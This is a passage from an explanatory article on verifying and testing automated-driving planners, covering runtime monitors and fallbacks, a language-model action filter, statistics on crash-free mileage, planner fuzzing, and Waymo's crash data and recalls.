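The difficulty is choosing a useful range of images. Most studies let every pixel vary by a small amount. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, point out that a range wide enough to include a night scene also includes pictures that no camera could take. They instead render the same view twice in a simulator, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun, and blend the two:

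x(s) = x_clear + s·(x_cond − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The calculation then has only one unknown, the strength s.

The safety property is that the car stays in its lane. A car 2.16 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.67 m to spare on each side. At speed v, with wheelbase L, a steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves the car sideways by about v²T²Δδ/(2L). At 20 mph (8.9 m/s), and with a value of T fitted to simulated driving, the largest tolerable error is 0.84 degrees.

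Ghalan and colleagues verified four networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. On a simulated urban road, one calculation covered every strength of disturbance at 133 camera positions and took minutes on a single graphics processor. They found conditions in which a network trained only in clear weather failed, without a test drive in those conditions. They also found preliminary evidence of failures at intermediate strengths, which testing only the weakest and strongest disturbances would miss.

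The networks controlled only the steering, at one fixed speed, and the property does not cover other road users. The blends are also artificial, since an equal mix of a day scene and a night scene is not a real dusk scene. The researchers had rejected a physical formula for fog because the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's fog, although the pictures looked similar. A network could likewise react differently to a blend than to the conditions the blend is meant to represent.

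Each of these bounds applies to a single image. Verifying a whole drive is harder, because every command changes what the network receives next and the overestimates accumulate. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) reports that such closed-loop verification is limited to networks of a few hundred neurons, whereas the planners it studies often contain millions.

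They therefore verify a tracking controller of at most 100 neurons. The large planner generates sample plans in advance, and the software computes everywhere the robot could go while the small controller follows each one. Plans that stay safe go into a library for use during operation. This improved safety in simulations of ground robots and quadcopters and on a real wheeled robot. But the method requires knowing the safe area in advance, and on a street that area changes as traffic moves.

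Guan and colleagues similarly conclude that most public research on end-to-end driving reports better benchmark scores instead of formal guarantees, and that verification of large driving networks lags far behind testing.

### A monitor with a fallback

Engineers can leave the planner unproven and check its output during the drive. In the Simplex pattern, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Causal Scene Narration*, a verified safety controller runs alongside an unverified controller that drives better. Each cycle has up to four steps:

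1. **Proposal.** The learned planner outputs a trajectory.
2. **Check.** A runtime monitor tests whether the fallback would still work after the car has followed the trajectory for one cycle.
3. **Switch.** If it would not, the monitor rejects the trajectory and the fallback takes over, for example by braking along a fail-safe trajectory.
4. **Return.** The planner gets control back once its proposals pass again. Designers may require several passes in a row, so that control does not jump back and forth.

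Let S_b be the set of states from which the fallback alone avoids a collision for every behaviour in D. The monitor accepts a command u in state x only if

x′(x, u, d) ∈ S_b for all d ∈ D

where x′ is the state one cycle later. By the same induction as for the BMW's checker, a car that starts in S_b stays there. The proof contains no assumption about the planner, which is why the BMW could stop safely even with a planner that chose speeds at random.

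### Filtering a language model's decisions

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies this pattern to a language model. The software describes the traffic in words and prompts the model for three actions, ranked from best to worst. Each action combines a change of speed with a choice of lane, such as "accelerate" and "right lane".

The software translates each action into a logical formula. For example, "accelerate" means that acceleration stays above 0.2 m/s² throughout. The software then computes the states the car could reach while satisfying the formula and avoiding the regions predicted for other road users. If no such states remain at some time step, it rejects the action and tries the next. If all three actions fail, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

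In one example, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice, accelerating into the right lane, failed the collision check because the car ahead left no reachable state after 2.4 seconds. Its second choice, keeping its speed and moving right, also failed. The third, slowing down in its own lane, passed. When German traffic rules were added, the third choice failed too, because the car could not keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, and only the fail-safe stop remained.

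The computed set is slightly larger than the true one, so an empty set proves that an action is impossible, but a drivable trajectory may not exist even when the set is non-empty. A trajectory planner still has to find one, and the guarantee depends on the fail-safe trajectory.

Lin and colleagues compared their system with DiLu, another language-model planner, on a simulated motorway. These are the results for dense traffic on four lanes, with 30 six-second runs per row:

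| Planner and prediction | Runs without a collision | Steps spent on fail-safe braking | Mean distance in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | – | 94.8 m |
| SANDRA, most likely movements | 73.3% | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| SANDRA, most likely movements and traffic rules | 96.7% | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| SANDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
| SANDRA, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

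The language model was the same in all four SANDRA rows, so the differences come from the check. With set-based prediction, the car avoided every collision and lost little distance. The traffic rules made it brake much more often, partly because most runs began with the car closer to the one ahead than the rules allow. Thirty runs without a collision would still be consistent with a collision rate of nearly 10 per cent, so the argument for safety depends mainly on the proof.

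The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a car at 15 m/s would travel 83 m in that time. A smaller model running locally took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 possible actions was faster than querying either model, so the language model is useful for choosing a sensible action, not for finding a safe one quickly.

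### Finding a way past the obstacle

A monitor that only brakes can leave the car stuck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) provides a way to recover. It adds a separate detection system and a rule-based check to an existing planner. The check scores each proposed trajectory for collisions, lane keeping and progress. If every trajectory fails, a vision-language model selects a manoeuvre from a library, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle. The same check tests the manoeuvre, and the model can revise it if it is rejected.

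The researchers added these parts one at a time to a planner called SparseDriveV2. They tested it on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes that includes unfamiliar hazards:

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
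| Complete system with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The check alone prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful routes, because the car had no alternative to a cautious stop. Adding recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again, but collisions nearly tripled from their lowest level. Even with perfect information about the scene, some trajectories passed the check and still ended in a collision. The check compares a score with a threshold and does not prove that an accepted trajectory leaves the car a way to avoid a collision.

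In a separate comparison on 160 of the routes, an RSS monitor that could only request braking lowered the planner's success rate from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent. The complete system raised it to 83.8 per cent.

### Monitors that are themselves learned

Some researchers use a neural network as the monitor, hoping it will recognise dangers that are hard to write as rules. Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, draw the planned path onto the camera image and have a vision-language model judge whether it is safe. By itself, one model flagged only 4.6 per cent of the paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds. After the researchers calibrated its alarms with a conformal method, it flagged 89.6 per cent of them, but also 51.8 per cent of the safe paths.

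In this test, about one path in six was unsafe, and three alarms in four were false. If only one path in a thousand were unsafe, and the same shares of safe and unsafe paths set off alarms, there would be about 580 false alarms for every correct one, and a car that braked at each alarm would make little progress.

Yu and colleagues examined 150 pairs of Alpamayo's written reasoning and trajectories by hand to check whether each trajectory did what the reasoning described. In a third of the pairs, the reasoning was unreliable, mostly because it described something that was not there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. In 26 of the other 100 pairs, the trajectory did not match the reasoning. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched.

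A mismatch between a trajectory and its explanation is therefore a useful warning sign. The most accurate automatic monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe trajectories it missed matched their explanations, so even a perfect consistency check would accept them. The monitor also depends on the explanations being reliable, which people had confirmed by hand in this study.

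### Whether a verified monitor makes any planner safe

The Simplex proof holds for any planner, but only if the monitor receives correct information, the fallback works from the current state, and the switch happens in time.

Errors in perception often carry over to the monitor. Jain and colleagues had a vision-language model list facts about the scene, such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead, and then removed any of Drive-JEPA's paths that contradicted them. Engineers can trace every intervention to a stated fact, which makes mistakes easier to investigate. But the model missed about a third of the red lights in real images, and the check cannot stop a car for a light that is not on the list. A separate detection system helps, as *AutoAgent0* found, if it does not make the same mistakes as the planner.

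The fallback must also be able to prevent a collision. When SANDRA considered only the most likely movements of other road users, the car sometimes reached a state with no safe action left, and emergency braking could not prevent one. The monitor had checked the wrong set D in earlier cycles. In Jain and colleagues' system, the car follows the planner's original choice if the check rejects all 32 paths. This is reasonable in an experiment on how facts affect driving, but it provides no protection when every path is dangerous.

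Delays make S_b smaller. If the fallback takes 0.3 seconds to start braking, the car that needed 14.1 m to stop from 15 m/s needs 18.6 m. If the monitor ignores this delay and switches to the fallback at 14.1 m, the car hits a stationary obstacle at about 8.5 m/s. One of the language models that Yu and colleagues tested took 3.75 seconds to give a verdict on the reasoning, during which a car at 15 m/s would travel 56 m. A faster model answered in about 0.1 seconds but flagged 38 of the 91 safe trajectories.

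An intervention can also cause harm. Li and colleagues tested a monitor designed to detect when a planner steers against its instructions. It never detected a conflict, yet the car drove worse when the researchers combined it with more detailed scene descriptions for the planner. The monitor also limited the control commands, which cut short evasive manoeuvres the planner had begun. Guan and colleagues want researchers to report how often a safety layer intervenes and how this affects progress and comfort, because a good safety score can otherwise hide a poor planner or a car that barely moves.

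### Mistakes that distances do not reveal

Li and colleagues note that existing safety layers, including RSS and control barrier functions, work with distances and speeds. They are not designed to detect when a planner has misread an instruction or reacted to an object that does not exist.

Suppose a police officer is directing traffic at a junction. The automated vehicle has a green light, but the officer signals it to stop and waves the cross traffic through. The planner misreads the signal and proposes to drive on. A monitor that predicts only movements allowed by the traffic lights expects the cross traffic to wait at red, so it accepts the plan. Because the officer has overridden the lights, the prediction may not include a crossing car until it passes the stop line, as with a driver who runs a red light.

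The opposite mistake passes the safety check even more easily. If the officer waves the ego vehicle through a red light and it doesn't move, it stays a safe distance from everything around it while the queue behind it grows.

Comparing the reasoning with the trajectory would not reveal either mistake, since a planner that misread the gesture could still produce a trajectory that matches its reasoning. Jain and colleagues' fact list has no entry for gestures, and adding one would help only if the vision model read them correctly.

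Detecting an officer is probably easier than interpreting the officer's gesture. The monitor could then enlarge D to include cross traffic from every direction, instead of assuming that others will obey the lights. This would make a collision less likely even if the planner misread the gesture, but the car might still block the road that the officer was trying to clear.

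## What tests and road records show

No proof so far covers a complete car, including its sensors, its maps and the remote staff who help it. Developers therefore also test the whole system and count its failures, but the failures that matter most are so rare that even a long record without one proves little.

### How many miles a clean record needs

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this with a short lemma. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, and p is below 0.1, the probability of seeing no failure in 1/p trials is

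(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e⁻² ≈ 0.135

The bound is loose, because for small p the true value is close to 0.37. A car that averages one fatal crash per million hours therefore has a better than one-in-three chance of completing a million hours without one, in which case its record would be indistinguishable from that of a car that never has a fatal crash.

After n trials without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05, where p is the failure rate per trial, which gives n ≈ 3/p. The BMW had no collisions in 127 trials, so the upper limit on its collision rate would be 2.4 per cent even if the researchers had drawn those trials at random from ordinary traffic.

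The US recorded about 1.34 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and the rate has stayed between roughly 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show with 95 per cent confidence that it does no worse than the 2022 rate, an automated fleet would have to drive 224 million miles without a death. Against a rate of 1.1, it would need 273 million. If one death occurred, the distance needed for the 2022 rate would rise to about 354 million miles. Showing that the fleet is ten times safer than the 2022 rate would take 2.2 billion miles without a death.

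Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a lower figure of 30 million miles for matching human drivers. They assume one fatal crash per million hours at 30 mph, or 3.3 per 100 million miles, and they count 1/p trials instead of 3/p. Correcting both strengthens their case against relying on mileage.

The miles must also resemble the driving that the claim is about, since a company can collect millions of easy miles on empty roads. Some companies instead count disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over, because they are more frequent than crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that driving on easy roads lowers this count too, and that near misses may be a poor guide to the rare situations that end in a crash.

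### New software and simulated drivers

A vehicle's road record is weaker evidence after a software update because the new version may contain a fault that the old one lacked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing must start again after a change to a single line of planning code. This is too strict for a small change whose effects engineers understand, but they do not always understand them. In 2025, a change to how Waymo's cars predicted the behavior of other road users led some of the cars to drive past stopped school buses.

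Restarting the mile count with each new software version would make the target unreachable. The affected Waymo software was the current version for 11 weeks. In that time, a fleet driving five million miles a week would cover 55 million miles, a quarter of what the rule of three requires.

Simulation can supply the test miles, but the simulated drivers must react to the car as real ones would. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking the simulator is as hard as checking the planner. In their example, engineers have shown that a simulator predicts one planner's crash rate to within one in a billion. They then install a new planner that, once in a hundred million cases, does something odd that confuses a human driver and causes a crash. The old planner never did this, so the engineers had no reason to model the driver's confusion.

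A simulator can still be useful for finding faults, because engineers can examine each failure and decide whether it could happen on a road.

### Searching a planner for faults

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used fuzzing to search for faults in the planner of Baidu's Apollo 7.0. Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs and using the results to choose the next ones.

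Apollo sorts traffic situations into 14 scenes, such as following a lane or turning right at a traffic light. The researchers read the planner's code to find which scenes can follow which, and found 80 possible transitions, of which they could test 30. They combined these with 32 behaviours of one other car, such as cutting in from the left while braking, to get 712 starting scenarios. Their test software then varied the other car's position, speed and manoeuvre. It favoured cases that scored as more hazardous, based on the distance between the cars and how far the Apollo-controlled car strayed from its lane and heading.

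A test case counted as hazardous if the automated vehicle hit something, stood still for too long or failed to complete its task. Of 20,635 test cases, 520 were hazardous. The researchers traced these by hand to 15 root causes, 14 of them previously unknown.

| What went wrong | Root causes | Hazardous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Collided or got stuck while steering around an obstacle | 2 | 91 |
| Hit a car that cut in or had stopped | 2 | 22 |
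| Got stuck, missed a turn or did not reach the destination | 7 | 250 |
| Failed to make an emergency stop or pull over | 4 | 157 |

At most 113 of the cases were collisions. The 157 failed emergency manoeuvres are more worrying than their place in the table suggests, because many guarantees depend on a working fallback.

In one of the collisions, the automated vehicle reliably detected a stopped car about 20 m ahead. It was still in a controllable state, because it needed only about 6.5 m to stop at its maximum braking of 6 m/s². But the part of the planner that smooths the path for comfort kept it from braking fully, and it hit the car.

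Another fault involved lane changes. Before planning one, Apollo checks that the centres of the two lanes are no further apart than the lane width plus a buffer, here 3.5 + 0.3 = 3.8 m. On one simulated road they were 3.88 m apart, 8 cm over the limit, so the planner could not plan a path into the next lane. It gave no warning that it was unable to follow its route.

A third fault left the car waiting forever at a stop sign. Apollo stops by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and only the planner's stop-sign scenario can remove it. If the car recalculated its route after its front had crossed the stop line, the planner classified the situation as ordinary lane following, so the wall stayed.

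Kim and colleagues corrected four of the 15 faults, and the failures disappeared without obvious side effects. They did not correct most of the others because that would have required adding missing functions or making changes to the path optimiser that might cause new faults elsewhere.

The software deliberately searched for hazardous cases, so their 2.5 per cent share is not a failure rate for the road. The rule of three also does not apply when such a search finds nothing, because it requires a random sample of the traffic the car will meet. In a nine-hour comparison, purely random testing found only four of the planner's faults, all in the first three hours, although the planner had at least 15.

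The tests also left much of the planner unexamined. In the parts of the code that the researchers measured, they exercised 84 per cent of the functions but only 63 per cent of the decisions. The stage of a right turn in which the car creeps forward never ran, because the car's settings always skipped it. The search included only one other car, so it could not have found the first error in König and colleagues' motorway planner, which requires two. It would also fail to detect that a planner drives past a stopped school bus, as long as the car hits nothing and reaches its destination.

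### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
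|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat Waymo's crashes as a Poisson count and the human benchmark as exact, so they account for random variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark.

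Such mistakes would have to be large to remove the effect. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Some of the cars were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but airbag deployments fell just as much. The result has also been stable, since Waymo's first comparison, after 7.1 million miles, found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

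Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71 per cent fewer in Phoenix. Most of the gap between the cities comes from the human crash rate, which Waymo puts at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix after adjusting for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo's own cars crashed at similar rates in both cities, 0.67 and 0.56 times per million miles.

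The largest reduction by crash type was at junctions, where the cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48 per cent, from 169 to 88, and made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals do not show in how many of these the Waymo car was hit from behind. A planner has less influence over such crashes, and under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for them.

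Waymo writes that it has not driven enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. At the 2022 national rate, there would be 3.6 deaths over the distance its cars have covered, though the rate on city streets may well differ. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo had driven too little on them.

### What independent researchers found

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that 22 per cent met that standard, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles.

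Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 per cent below the human rate, and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. The overall reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed 4 per cent more often than people, though they drove few miles there. This analysis agrees with Waymo's own on injuries, which is good evidence that the company's main result does not depend on its choice of method, although both analyses use the company's crash reports and mileage.

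IIHS is critical of the federal crash data. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for the others. IIHS president David Harkey said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that even studies with mileage are limited by how closely the human driving matches the automated driving, including in road type and conditions.

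According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, a report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans puts Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers, though the report acknowledges that Waymo has fewer injury crashes overall. A professional driver is a fair standard for a robotaxi, and a harder one to meet than the average motorist. But a single incident makes up a third of the report's statistical case. If the case rests on three crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the ride-hail rate, which is too wide to show which is safer.

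Regulators' standard of a competent and careful driver is also harder to meet than that of an average driver. Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger, but only in collision-avoidance tests. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover on real roads, so their crash rate can't be calculated for comparison.

### Fatal crashes replayed in simulation

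In a study published in 2021, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened with its system in place of one of the drivers. Using past crashes let the researchers study rare events without waiting for new ones.

When the system replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. This is limited evidence of skill in emergencies, because a system can avoid some crashes just by following traffic rules, such as by stopping at a red light that the original driver sped through.

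The other role, in which the system has to respond to someone else's mistake, is a better test of whether the planner keeps an escape route open. The system avoided 82 per cent of the crashes in that role. The remaining 18 per cent are not necessarily planning failures, since the car may have had no escape route, like the boxed-in car on the motorway.

The reconstruction records what the other driver did in the original crash, but nobody can know how that driver would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. All the crashes also come from human driving, so they don't include any that an automated car might cause through its own mistakes.

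Later road data support the general direction of the study's results, particularly the drop in junction crashes. But Waymo's public comparison counts crashes regardless of who started them, so there is still no road figure comparable to the 82 per cent.

### A child behind a parked car

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which describes a street at drop-off time with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The child ran across the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries.

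Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If so, the car reacted well once it could see the child, but that leaves open whether it should have been going more slowly. At the same steady braking rate, whatever it was, a car that began braking from the same point at √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph would have stopped just in time.

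The planner could have allowed for the possibility of a child running out, even though it could not have predicted that this child would. Using the values from the earlier passive-safety example, a car needs 2.9 m of sideways clearance to pass a parked vehicle at 17 mph, and must slow to about 6 mph if it has only 1 m. Few drivers go that slowly past every parked car, but there is good reason to do so near a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the place and the time.

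A guarantee of legal safety might not have covered the child at all, if the prediction excluded pedestrians who cross illegally.

### Cars that drove past school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025, after media reports of the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). According to a letter from NHTSA, the car had approached from a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

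NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, explains a related fault in 3,067 vehicles. The software was designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release on 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what others intended to do. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then calculated that they might be blocking it, and drove on to clear the way.

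Waymo dates the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus to 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated every affected car to prioritize waiting for the bus over clearing the way. The recall filing lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Austin's school district alone had counted 20 illegal passes by early January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026).

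A stopped bus with its lights flashing is one of the most predictable situations in traffic. The car was already in the correct, safe position, but the planner misjudged how to respond to the bus. As in the Cruise collision, the mistake was to move off again.

The cars continued to pass buses after the update, though not always for the same reason. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children, then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A proof about the planner would not have prevented this, because the planner acted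 on a wrong answer from a person.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update was supposedly complete. Bot Mutiny (2026), a blog that quotes the filing, dates the query to 6 November and reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

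The update did not end the problem, but it may have reduced the weekly rate of incidents. Most of the incidents came after the update, but that period lasted up to a year and the fleet was growing, whereas the known incidents before it fall within eight weeks. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot check whether the rate fell.

### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 2 July, lists six events in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs, and seven cars that drove between the cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo found that its software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. It stopped freeway driving, resumed it on 25 June before the last cars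 had received the software update, and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the problem returned in the autumn, with eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November, and that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days after another software change. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record, a register of AI incidents based on press reports, the DMV cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth that had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic.

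Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November, one covering closed freeway lanes and the other covering places where people direct traffic by hand. Early reports put the fleet at 3,871 vehicles, the figure from the summer recall, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488. Waymo said it knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault and was still working on a remedy.

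Better predictions of other drivers would not have kept the cars out of the closed lane, because cones do not move. The legal-safety check counts a closed lane as outside the road. But if the map or the perception system still marks the lane as open, the check can approve a plan that leads into it, where the software may not account for people on foot.

The recall for manual traffic control resembles the earlier example of a planner that misreads an officer at a junction. Rivers reports that cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The officers' instructions were lawful, and other traffic was presumably following them. A car that drives on against such a signal violates the assumption that it will drive lawfully, on which the other drivers' safety depends.

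Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus and closed-lane faults, so they do not affect its crash comparison. A fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly make a dangerous mistake that most people would recognise. Other people's caution or luck may have kept these faults from causing injuries so far.
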